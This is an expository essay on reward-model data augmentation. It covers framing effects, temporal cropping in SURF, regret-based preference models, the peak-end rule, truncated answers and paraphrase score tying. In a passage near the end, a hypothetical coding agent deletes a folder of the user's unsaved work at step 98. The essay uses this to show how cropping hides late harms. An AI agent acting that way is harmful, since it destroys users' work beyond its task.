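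An augmentation program complicates this, because it picks the wording without regard to the facts. A rater who knew that would have no reason to react to the wording. But raters usually don't know, and the reward model will later score texts whose writers did choose their words. If a doctor writes "15% of patients die" where most doctors would write "85% survive", the doctor may be hinting that the treatment is riskier than the alternatives. Tying the scores of the two wordings trains the reward model to ignore that hint.

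A rater may also have no settled preference that the wording could distort. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe someone who gives one quality between two and three times as much weight as another. Suppose this person gives accuracy more weight than warmth. They prefer an answer that scores 5 on both to one that scores 4 for accuracy and 6 for warmth, whatever the exact weight. But if the second answer scores 7.5 for warmth, the order depends on the weight. The second answer wins by 15.5 to 15 at a weight of 2, and the first wins by 20 to 19.5 at a weight of 3. If one wording draws attention to accuracy and another to warmth, the rater may choose differently each time without making a mistake either time.

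Leaving two answers unranked is different from being indifferent between them. If the rater were indifferent, a slight improvement to one answer would break the tie, but raising the warmth from 7.5 to 7.6 still leaves the answers unranked. No single score $u^*$ can represent these preferences, so a trainer who fits one decides a comparison that the rater left undecided.

McKenzie and colleagues summarise a further defence from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. When someone's values conflict, reasoning well means looking at the decision from several sides, and different descriptions can bring out different sides. Sartre's student, for example, felt that he should leave the country to fight the Nazis and also that he should stay to support his mother. A description that emphasises one duty might sway him without misleading him. Bermúdez applies this defence to problems of self-control, fairness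 and cooperation, but does not use it to explain simple risky choices like the disease problem.

All these arguments are about descriptions of something else, such as a treatment or a packet of beef. When a rater compares two written answers, the texts themselves are the options. "I am so sorry about your mother" and "I regret to note your mother's death" report the same event, but a grieving reader can reasonably prefer the first. This preference is consistent with description invariance, which only requires people to treat two descriptions of the same option alike.

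Tversky and Kahneman allowed for such cases in 1981, noting that framing can change how people experience an outcome, for example when someone thinks of a loss as something given up to gain a benefit. So the norm applies to a paraphrase only to the extent that readers value the answer for its facts. Readers may value a train timetable almost entirely for its facts, but facts are a small part of a condolence letter's value.

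### Do people disown it?

People seem to want their answers to the disease problem to be consistent, but they don't know how to make them so. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that respondents were typically puzzled when they saw that their two answers conflicted. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the certain option when the text was about saving lives and the gamble when it was about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent.

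Frisch, in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, put the question more systematically. She gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations deserved the same treatment. In the disease problem, 65% of the students had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% thought that they should differ. Another problem asked how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow. Most said they would play more if they had already paid for a club membership, and most also said that the payment *should* make a difference. Standard economic theory treats this as an error because the money is gone either way, but the students stood by it. (The tennis problem changes the circumstances as well as the words, so it is a framing effect only in a loose sense.)

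Consistent answers are also weak evidence of a reflective judgment. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, and 72% chose the same option both times. But their first answers depended on the wording. Of those who began with lives saved, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who began with deaths. Students who enjoy effortful thinking were more consistent (79% against 65%), but the first wording influenced them just as much. They seem to have noticed the repetition and kept their first answer. Lawson (2021) also found that showing people both versions openly made them more consistent, apparently because they anchored on the first. But Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, still found framing effects when people saw both versions with no delay and no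 attempt to disguise the connection.

The best evidence that people correct themselves comes from choices between lotteries. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students to make hypothetical retirement investments, then showed them pairs of their own conflicting choices and let them change one, both or neither. The 237 students who attended two sessions revised inconsistent choices 46.0% of the time, but consistent ones only 1.9% of the time. Inconsistencies between equivalent versions of a choice fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. One kind, which concerned whether to compare outcomes with what might have happened, did not decline. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, likewise found that many people want their lottery choices to follow the standard rules of rational choice, and revise choices that break those rules.

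Some participants in experiments like these may change their answers because they take the question as a hint that they should. Benjamin and colleagues' students rarely revised consistent choices, which shows that they did not change answers whenever someone asked, but they may still have been responding to the visible conflict. McKenzie and colleagues also point to recent findings that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering two frames differently, and that arguments for and against description invariance barely change their minds.

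The claim that people disown their sensitivity to wording is therefore strongest for lotteries, where anyone can check by arithmetic that two versions match. It is weaker for verbal descriptions and weakest for paraphrased answers, where readers may disagree about whether the two versions are equivalent.

### Should a reward model represent the reflective judgment?

Benjamin and colleagues give a philosophical reason for preferring reconsidered choices. Many accounts of well-being and value appeal to what a person would want after full deliberation and without cognitive errors, and a reconsidered choice is presumably closer to that than a first reaction. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, since moving partway towards ideal conditions might not bring someone's choices closer to the ideal ones. But they at least asked people to reconsider, whereas a designer who adds a consistency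 penalty usually has no reconsidered judgments, so the penalty is based on a guess about what raters would say on reflection.

The purpose of the reward model also matters. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that someone facing a difficult decision can do better by asking "What will I feel then?" than by asking what they want now. A patient may agree on reflection that two statements of a survival rate are equivalent and still find one of them much more frightening to read. If a chatbot helps patients choose between treatments, its designer has good reason to want a reward model that ignores the difference. If the chatbot writes to patients who have already chosen, how the message feels may be most of what matters, and a reward model that ignored it would work less well.

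### What raw labels can settle

In the disease problem, raters' choices differ between the two versions, so a reward model trained to be invariant matches fewer of them. Suppose the trainer collects equal numbers of choices on each version and forces the model to give both the same score gap between the certain option and the gamble. The best fit then averages the two groups, predicting that 47% of raters will choose the certain option, which corresponds to a gap of −0.12. The model therefore scores the gamble higher in both versions and matches 53% of the raters' choices, compared with 75% for a model that could treat the versions differently.

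If many of the labels contain a framing error, a model that corrects the error should match fewer of them, so this drop does not prove the designer wrong.

High agreement with raters' choices would not show that the designer was right either. Suppose the trainer shows raters only the lives-saved version and copies their labels to the deaths version. The resulting model favours the certain option and agrees with 72% of the choices in a test set made in the same way. If the trainer shows raters only the deaths version, the model favours the gamble and agrees with 78%. Both models are perfectly invariant and match their own test labels as well as any model could, but they recommend opposite programmes. Similarly, a model that ignored the overdose in the long answer would agree completely with raters who missed it, even though they would be horrified to learn what they had missed.

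Imposing invariance thus requires two value judgments from the designer. The first is that a certain difference should not count, and the second is that the labels from one version, or some average of both, should decide the common score. A moderate consistency weight $\lambda$ still requires both judgments, and because it only shrinks the difference between the versions' scores, the resulting reward model neither predicts raters' choices accurately nor treats equivalent descriptions alike. Raw labels can show how strongly raters react to an alteration, and so how much the designer is overriding. To justify overriding that reaction, the designer needs different evidence, such as what raters say when they see both versions together and are asked whether the difference should matter.

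## Cutting trajectories and texts short

Paraphrasing is meant to keep all the content of the original, but shortening a clip or a text deliberately removes some of it. If a clip of a robot loses its last ten steps, it may no longer show whether the robot reached its goal. The long and short clips then no longer describe the same behaviour, so description invariance gives no reason to judge them alike. Whether a preference survives the cut depends on what the rater cares about and where in the clip that appears.

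### Temporal cropping in SURF

Park and colleagues call their method *temporal cropping*. It turns a pair of segments that already has a preference label into a shorter pair:

1. Take two segments of 60 steps each.
2. Draw one length at random, between 45 and 55 steps, for both crops.
3. Draw a starting point for each segment separately, so that one crop might cover steps 1 to 50 and the other steps 8 to 57.
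4. Give the shorter pair the label of the original pair.

The two crops need equal lengths because the reward model adds up its scores over the steps of a segment. If every step scored 0.1, a 55-step crop would outscore a 45-step crop by one point just because it is longer. The starting points can differ, so a single judged pair can be cropped in 1,441 ways.

The program cuts the two segments at different points, so the method needs separate ranking, not just joint ranking, to make the copied label correct. If $A$ beats $B$, every 45-step stretch of $A$ must beat every 45-step stretch of $B$. This cannot hold for all pairs. If $A$ is steps 1 to 60 of a run and $B$ is steps 16 to 75 of the same run, both contain steps 16 to 60, and that stretch cannot beat itself. Such overlaps are presumably rare when the program draws segments from many runs. For ordinary pairs, Park and colleagues reason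 that a human teacher may well have the same preference between slightly shifted or resized clips.

SURF adds cropping and pseudo-labels to PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns a reward from preferences and trains an agent on it. In tests on simulated robots, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks and all three locomotion tasks. On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF's agent did as well with 400 preference labels as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE alone was far behind with the same number and needed about 2,500 labels to catch up.

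Cropping accounted for part of this gain. It improved results both with and without pseudo-labels on a walking task with 100 labels and on two manipulation tasks. Multiplying the numbers that describe the robot's state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to them made PEBBLE worse. Combining either method with cropping gave no further improvement.

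Park and colleagues also varied the *cropping range*, which is half the difference between the longest and the shortest crop. The usual range is 5, which gives crops of 45 to 55 steps. On the walking task, ranges of 2, 5, 10 and 20 all beat PEBBLE without cropping, although 20 did slightly worse than 10. The researchers conclude that the method is robust to this setting. It may be less robust on other tasks, since different stretches of steady walking look much alike.

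A scripted teacher produced all the labels in these experiments. No person judged the original clips or the crops, so the results don't show whether human preferences survive cropping. A higher agent score shows only that the copied labels were useful on balance, not how many were correct by the teacher's standard. The teacher could easily have labeled every crop exactly, and comparing those labels with the copied ones would have given the *flip rate*, the share of pairs whose true preference the augmentation reverses.

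A scripted teacher's labels can also differ from people's on the original clips. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task in which a simulated cheetah should run. The scripted teacher counts only forward speed, so between a cheetah standing still and one lying down but still moving forward a little, it prefers the second, which people typically would not.

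### Many crops from one label

Hu and colleagues make 20 crops from each judged pair instead of one, cutting 50-step segments to between 35 and 45 steps. Cropping plays a supporting role in their method, whose main idea is to ask for labels on the agent's most recent behaviour. When they added the parts one at a time, cropping helped on most tasks but not all. They also tried 0, 10, 20 and 100 crops per pair. Twenty was generally a good choice, and more did not reliably help, as one would expect if the crops mostly repeat a single judgment. Copying a label adds no information about the rater, and if the label is wrong for most of the crops, extra copies repeat the mistake.

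They also ran SURF and PEBBLE on their own selection of tasks. SURF did better than PEBBLE in 9 of 15 combinations of task and number of labels, and worse in the other 6, which included all three tasks with doors and drawers. The table shows five of the combinations, with total reward per episode in the first three rows and success rate in the last two.

| Task and number of labels | Trained on true reward | PEBBLE | SURF |
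|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 |
| Unlocking a door, 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Results varied greatly across each method's five runs, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points on the door tasks, so no single row is strong evidence. SURF also uses pseudo-labels, which may explain why it lost where it did. Still, the results make it doubtful that SURF's gains on manipulation tasks are as general as Park and colleagues' experiments suggest.

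Hu and colleagues ran one small test with human preferences, in which they themselves provided 100 labels for the running cheetah. Their full method, including the crops, did better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels. The cheetah also moved more naturally than the one trained by the scripted teacher, because that cheetah sometimes rolled over. The test compared whole methods, so it does not show how much cropping contributed. The raters judged only full segments, so it also does not show whether they would have made the same choices between the crops.

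### When the ranking survives a crop

We can work out exactly when a copied label is correct if the rater, like the scripted teacher, compares *partial returns*. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards earned within it. Let $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ be the partial returns of the two segments, and suppose that $A$ wins by $D = R(A) - R(B)$. If the crop removes steps worth $c_A$ from $A$ and steps worth $c_B$ from $B$, the new difference is

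$$D - (c_A - c_B)$$

So $A$ still ranks higher if $c_A - c_B < D$. The ranking reverses if the crop removes over $D$ more reward from $A$ than from $B$, and the two segments tie if the difference is exactly $D$.

This condition is easy to meet when behaviour is steady. If each segment earns a constant reward per step, cutting both from 60 steps to 50 reduces the difference in their total rewards to five sixths of its original size but doesn't change which segment is preferred. The preference weakens slightly, since a gap of 0.8 becomes 0.67, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of choosing $A$ falls from 69% to 66%.

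Cropping also preserves the order of two segments when the winner's lead in total reward is large enough. SURF removes between 5 and 15 steps from each segment. If every step earns between 0 and 1, this can shrink the lead by at most 15, so the winner stays ahead whenever its lead is more than 15.

The condition fails when a segment earns most of its reward in a few steps near either end. Suppose that in segment $A$, a robot reaches for a button and presses it on the 60th and last step, earning its only reward, 1. In segment $B$, the robot stays still and earns 0.01 at each of the 60 steps. $A$ wins by 1 to 0.6. A 50-step crop can start at any of 11 points, and only the last includes the press. At the other 10, $A$ earns 0 and $B$ earns 0.5, so the order flips. These crops remove 0.9 more reward from $A$ than from $B$, which exceeds $A$'s original lead of 0.4.

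Averaged over all lengths from 45 to 55 steps, about 90% of the crops of this pair have a label that wrongly favours $A$. The training data might not include the original pair to correct these labels, since Hu and colleagues' algorithm trains the reward model on the crops rather than on the full segments.

The position of the reward matters more than its size. Every crop of 45 steps or more includes steps 16 to 45, so no crop would have removed the button press if the robot had made it in the middle half of the segment. Avoiding the bad crops would require knowing where the rewards are, which is what the trainer is using preferences to learn.

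### Do people add up the reward they see?

The calculation assumes that raters judge a clip by the reward within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge decisions instead. Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that an ideal agent could still collect from state $s$. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

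$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

A segment's regret is the reward that was available at the start, minus both the reward the agent collected and the reward still available at the end. An agent that makes no mistakes has zero regret, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same except that a segment's score is now the negative of its regret.

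Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so a rater who used partial return would have no preference. The regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, where the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

Knox and colleagues also give an example in which the two models rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In one clip, a car drives at high speed towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The scrape is the only event in either clip that lowers the reward, so the partial return model ranks the clip that ends before the crash higher, while the regret model ranks the escape higher. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers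 will agree with the regret model's ranking.

Suppose, for example, that a safe state is worth 10, a state where a crash is unavoidable is worth −90, and a scrape gives a reward of −20. The first car starts in a safe state and ends in one where a crash is unavoidable, so its regret is $10 - (0 - 90) = 100$. The second car starts in a state worth −10, because the best it can do is scrape the wall and then be safe. Its regret is $-10 - (-20 + 10) = 0$.

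To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. Fuel, coins and roadblocks changed the total by small amounts. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths. Removing workers who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

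Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. On held-out data, its cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These figures correspond to giving each actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so even regret was a weak predictor. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people tended to prefer the path that improved the van's situation more between its first and last states, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Where a clip starts and ends therefore seems to affect judgments independently of partial return.

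People may find it harder to judge regret outside this game. The workers had learned all the rewards and could see the whole map, including the destination. Someone watching two seconds of a robot arm may not know what it is about to do, or what else it could have done. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do in areas where they have little expertise.

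### How cropping changes regret

Cropping changes the first and last states of a clip, and regret depends on both. Suppose the program removes the end of the first car's clip, including the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash. The clip now ends in a state worth 10 instead of −90, so its regret falls from 100 to 0. A rater who had an overwhelming reason to prefer the car that escaped now has no reason to prefer either car, but the copied label still records the original preference.

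The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its steps, so a condition like the one for partial return applies. Cropping preserves the ranking unless the removed steps account for at least the whole difference in regret. No step can have negative regret, so if $A$ contains no mistakes, neither does any crop of $A$. Cropping might then remove all of $B$'s mistakes and produce a tie, but it can't put $B$ ahead. Under partial return, by contrast, as in the button example, cropping can put $B$ ahead even if $A$ contains no mistakes.

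Copying $A$'s label onto the steps before the press may therefore be correct for a rater who judges by regret. Suppose pressing the button also starts a machine that earns 0.03 per step from then on. Each step the robot in $B$ stands still earns 0.01 but delays the machine by one step, for a net loss of 0.02. $B$'s regret is 1.2 over the full 60 steps and 1.0 over any 50-step crop. The robot in $A$ goes straight to the button, so its regret is zero in every crop. The rater prefers $A$ with probability 77% in the full clips and 73% in the crops, including the 10 of 11 crops where partial return favours $B$.

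But the result depends on the task. If there is no machine and the episode ends after 60 steps, the robot in $B$ makes only one mistake, standing still on the first step. After that, it no longer has time to reach the button, so standing still is the best it can do. Ten of the 11 possible crops of $B$ leave out the first step and so contain no mistake. On those crops, a rater who judges by regret would choose between $A$ and $B$ at random.

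*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what a reward model learns when raters judge by regret but the trainer assumes partial return. The model learns an estimate of each action's *advantage*, which is zero for the best available action and negative for anything worse. If the estimate is exact, an agent that treats it as a reward still behaves optimally. In the example with the machine, a step towards the button has an advantage of 0 and standing still has an advantage of −0.02, so the model should score the step towards the button higher. The copied label is therefore right about which action is better, even though the reward within the crop is 0 for the step towards the button and 0.01 for standing still.

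This might also explain some of the success of cropping with scripted teachers. The copied labels give credit to the steps that lead up to a reward, which can help an agent learn. Hu and colleagues found that agents sometimes learned faster from the learned reward than from the true one, and they suggest that the learned reward contains information about the longer term. They do not attribute this to cropping in particular, and the copied labels can distort the reward in other ways.

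### Teaching raters what to judge

A trainer could tell raters how to judge clips instead of guessing how they do it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. In one experiment they showed each path's partial return or regret next to it. In others they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, or changed only the wording of the question. The control groups saw no numbers and had no special training. In the training and wording experiments, they answered the question "Which path do you prefer?"

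| Method | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Clear | Clear |
| Training and judging in the same game | Clear | Clear |
| Training in one game, judging in another | Clear | None |
| Changing the question | Small | Too small to be significant |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, since a trainer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training people is more practical, but training in regret did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, and the people trained in regret did report more trouble concentrating. Training in regret may also have had less room to help, because in the new game untrained people followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return.

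The question that raters answer can determine whether a label copied to a crop is right. To encourage raters to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" If raters took that question literally in the button example, their preference would flip in 10 of the 11 crops. To encourage them to judge by regret, the researchers asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In the version with the machine, a preference based on that question would not flip in any of the crops. A trainer who plans to crop segments could therefore choose the question with the crops in mind. The experiment had only nine people per group, but its small effects suggest that changing the question will not get most raters to judge by the intended standard.

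Training people to use partial return makes the effect of a crop easiest to calculate. In the single-game experiment, however, reward models that assumed partial return performed poorly when they learned from people trained to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the known problem that very different reward functions can produce the same preferences under partial return.

### The weight of endings

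Neither model accounts for how people remember an experience. In an experiment by Kahneman et al. (1993), people put a hand in cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still found painful, though less so. When later asked which trial they would rather repeat, most people chose the longer one.

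*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes this study as one of three that first demonstrated the *peak–end rule*, by which people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose that the pain is 1 unit per second at 14°C and falls steadily to 0.6 by the end of the longer trial. The total pain is 60 in the short trial and 84 in the long one, so people who wanted the least total pain would choose the short trial. The average of the worst and last moments is 1.0 in the short trial and 0.8 in the long one, so the rule predicts that people will choose the long trial, as most did.

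If a program cut the last 30 seconds from the longer trial, the two trials would be identical and the preference would disappear, even though the cut would remove only the least painful third. SURF's crops remove a smaller share of each segment, but they nearly always change the ending. A 50-step crop of a 60-step segment keeps the original last step for only one of its 11 possible starting points. Losing the ending makes no difference to a clip of steady walking, but it could make a large difference if a robot stumbles or recovers at the end.

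The effect in the cold-water experiment may not be the same size for people comparing two short videos of a robot. The participants were remembering their own pain, and someone who can replay a clip has less need to rely on memory. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that removing a short segment has only a small effect on a judgment.

### Reward models trained on half an answer

The corresponding alteration for text is to keep the beginning of an answer and delete the rest. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in each judged pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their length, kept the original labels, and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the models' overall scores, in per cent.

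| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

On all four datasets, models trained on the first half of each answer scored about as well as models trained on whole answers, or better. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the information about which answer is better comes early in the text, which they call a *shallow preference signal*.

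They considered whether this was a side effect of how language models write. A model produces one word at a time, so a good opening may make a good continuation more likely. To check, they used the SHP dataset, in which people wrote both the answers and the preference labels. They found the same pattern, with a drop of only three percentage points when the answers were shortened to a quarter of their length.

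The overall scores hide large differences between types of question. With the Skywork data, the score for ordinary chat fell from 80.7% with full answers to 70.4% with the first 40%, and to 58.7% with the first third. Over the same range, the score for reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0% and then fell back to 70.6%. The safety score hardly changed. With the RLHFlow data, the whole gain from halving the answers came from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while the other three categories stayed roughly level. Even with the SHP data, training on only the first third lowered the score for difficult chat questions from 60.4% to 51.6%, which is close to guessing.

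Something in the later text probably made the reward models less accurate. People are unlikely to judge a piece of reasoning better from its first 40% than from the whole, since the conclusion usually comes at the end. Qi and colleagues, who built the reward models from a small language model with about two billion parameters, suggest that truncation removes noise. If so, the improvement reflects what a small network can learn from these datasets and is little evidence of how people would judge a truncated answer.

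They found a similar limit when they trained a language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They had a language model judge compare its answers with a standard model's, and adjusted the results for length. The trained model won 24.9% of the time after learning from full answers and 25.2% after learning from the first halves. After learning from only the first quarters, it won 21.1%, slightly less than the 21.5% it had won before this training.

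Qi and colleagues do not recommend truncation as a way to match human values, warning that it may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people want. They think the results reveal a weakness in current training, which may teach models to begin their answers well but neglect the rest.

### Why useful labels can still be wrong

Nobody in these experiments asked raters to compare the shortened answers. The benchmark scores show that the copied labels were useful for training, but labels can be useful even if many of them are wrong. Suppose raters would prefer one opening to another 69% of the time, but copying labels from the full answers reverses the verdict in 30% of cases, regardless of content. The labels then favour the better opening with a probability of $0.69 \times 0.7 + 0.31 \times 0.3$, or about 58%. The preference looks weaker than it is, but a reward model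 with enough data would still learn the right order, because random errors reverse the order only when they flip more than half of the labels.

The copied labels can also be interpreted more charitably, as targets for prediction. A reward model that sees only the beginning of an answer, with a label for the whole, learns to predict how good the complete answer will be rather than to judge the part it has read. These predictions can be accurate on average, because writers who begin well tend to finish well, but they are wrong when a good beginning leads to a bad end.

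Suppose someone asks how to change a car wheel. One answer is dull but correct, and the other is friendly, clear and well organised, but its last sentence tells the reader to leave the wheel nuts loose for the drive home. Raters who read both answers in full will prefer the dull one, but they would probably prefer the friendly one if they read only the first halves. If a trainer copies the label from the full answers to the first halves, the reward model learns from this pair that dull explanations are better than clear ones. It can't learn that the advice about wheel nuts is bad, because that sentence has been cut. If few pairs in the test set have errors that appear so late, the problem will barely affect the benchmark score.

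The same thing can happen with transcripts of AI agents, which may be much longer. Suppose two coding agents each take 100 steps to fix a bug. The first is slow and clumsy but succeeds. The second finds the cause quickly and writes a neat fix, then deletes a folder of the user's unsaved work at step 98. A crop of 83 steps, about the same proportion as in SURF, has 18 possible starting points, and only 3 of them include the deletion. In the other 15 crops, the second agent looks better but is still labeled as the worse one. Keeping only the beginning of each transcript, as Qi and colleagues do with answers, would remove the deletion every time.

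The robot's steps before it pressed the button helped it succeed, so they deserved some of the credit. But the second coding agent did nothing wrong in its first 97 steps, so the deletion shouldn't be blamed on them. Whether a label applies to part of a trajectory depends on whether that part led to the outcome, which can't be determined from the label or the length of the crop.

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about robots in *Event2Reward*. A failed attempt can include progress and a successful one can include setbacks, so judging only the whole attempt doesn't show when things got better or worse. For example, if a robot drops a cup it is moving to a shelf, it is hard to say how much progress remains, but there is clearly less than just before the drop.

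They therefore collected comparisons between moments within an attempt. A language model and human annotators separately marked where progress stalled, reversed or recovered, and a third party reviewed their disagreements. On 8,146 of the recordings, the two agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time. Nie and colleagues then took a reward model that had learned from successful attempts and trained it further on either these local comparisons or preferences between whole attempts. On four simulated tasks, robots that learned from the reward model improved more when it had been trained on the local comparisons.

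## Rewording and restyling written answers

Paraphrasing preference data relies on the assumption that people value two answers equally if they mean the same thing. This assumption can fail because the paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, or because people may value an answer for more than its meaning. Better paraphrasing programs can fix only the first problem.

### Does the paraphrase keep the meaning?

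Wahle (2025) shows in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* that whether two sentences mean the same thing often depends on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is a nightclub. Replacing "chihuahua" with "dog" can work in "My chihuahua is sick", but it changes the meaning of "I dislike chihuahuas", because the speaker may like other dogs.

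Paraphrases can add information, even in examples from research on paraphrasing. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which "they" becomes "the ship's owners" and "the cargo" becomes "the explosives". A reader who knows the story will accept both changes, but one who has read only the original sentence learns two new facts from the paraphrase.

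A paraphrase can also keep an answer's meaning but no longer fit the question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question that asks which two terms describe weather. A program reworded the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Two annotators objected that the question had asked for terms.

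Raters seem to accept changes of wording much more readily than changes of content. In the human evaluation for *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), they generally accepted synonyms and new word orders, but strongly penalised small shifts in facts or implied intent and any inference the original did not support.

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested one of the simplest kinds of paraphrase, in which a program replaces words in both answers of a judged pair with synonyms and keeps the label. The paper also tested whether reward models detect small changes that matter, such as the one-letter difference between "What does RAM stand for?" and "What does ROM stand for?", which need different answers. On pairs of similar prompts like these, a reward model with seven billion parameters picked the right answer 53.6% of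 the time, barely better than guessing, while people picked it 82.8% of the time. Training with synonyms raised the model's accuracy only to 56.5%. A reward model has to treat "begin" and "start" as equivalent but distinguish "RAM" from "ROM", and training it to score paraphrases alike teaches only the first skill.

Wu and colleagues told a language model, Llama-3-70B, to write paraphrases that maintained the style and kept the meaning completely unchanged. In the ocean example, "Dolphin and shark" became "Shark and dolphin". The other answer grew from 8 words to 14 and lost the claim that sharks, whales and dolphins are common.

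Paraphrasing is one of 28 transformations in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, and some of the others are much rougher. One converts the text to speech and back, which turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark" in one answer and "sharks" into "sharps" in the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee equivalent meaning for transformations of this kind. They rely on small-scale manual checks for transformations that a machine learning model produced, including the paraphrases.

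### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrasing

There is good reason to want reward models that are less sensitive to wording. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to reward boxed answers, though few people would consider a box a reason to prefer a solution.

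Their remedy is score tying. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations in which each answer has ratings. For an answer $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, training minimises

$$\big(r(y)-s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(y)-r(\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Training therefore penalises a gap between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase ten times as heavily as an equally large error in predicting the rating. Nobody rated the paraphrases, so the training data don't show whether people like them less. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained a standard model without paraphrases, and another with paraphrases that were given the same ratings as the original answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the standard and tied models scored the better answer higher, before and after the benchmark's transformations.

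| Type of question | Original: standard | Original: tied | Transformed: standard | Transformed: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues measure robustness by how many percentage points a model loses when the program transforms the answers. Score tying reduced this loss from 15.3 to 7.9 points for ordinary chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 for difficult chat, from 9.2 to 5.8 for safety, and from 20.7 to 15.8 for reasoning. Copying the ratings also helped, but less.

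Part of this improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original answers. For ordinary chat, the accuracy loss shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on transformed answers and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. For safety, the tied model was less accurate on both, and the loss shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals than on the transformed answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. It has no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, yet accuracy on transformed reasoning problems went up.

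The results for paraphrases alone are surprising, since the model trained on paraphrases. The loss fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points for ordinary chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 for difficult chat, and it rose from 4.9 to 5.5 for reasoning. On difficult chat, the tied model was therefore correct on only about 60% of the paraphrased pairs, compared with about 64% for the standard model. Nearly all of its gain in robustness there came from other transformations, such as typing errors and quotation marks. Wu and colleagues reasonably count this as a success because it shows that the training generalises, but the model did not get better at judging paraphrases of difficult answers. This may be because the better answer in these pairs often differs only subtly from the worse one, and the paraphrase blurs the difference.

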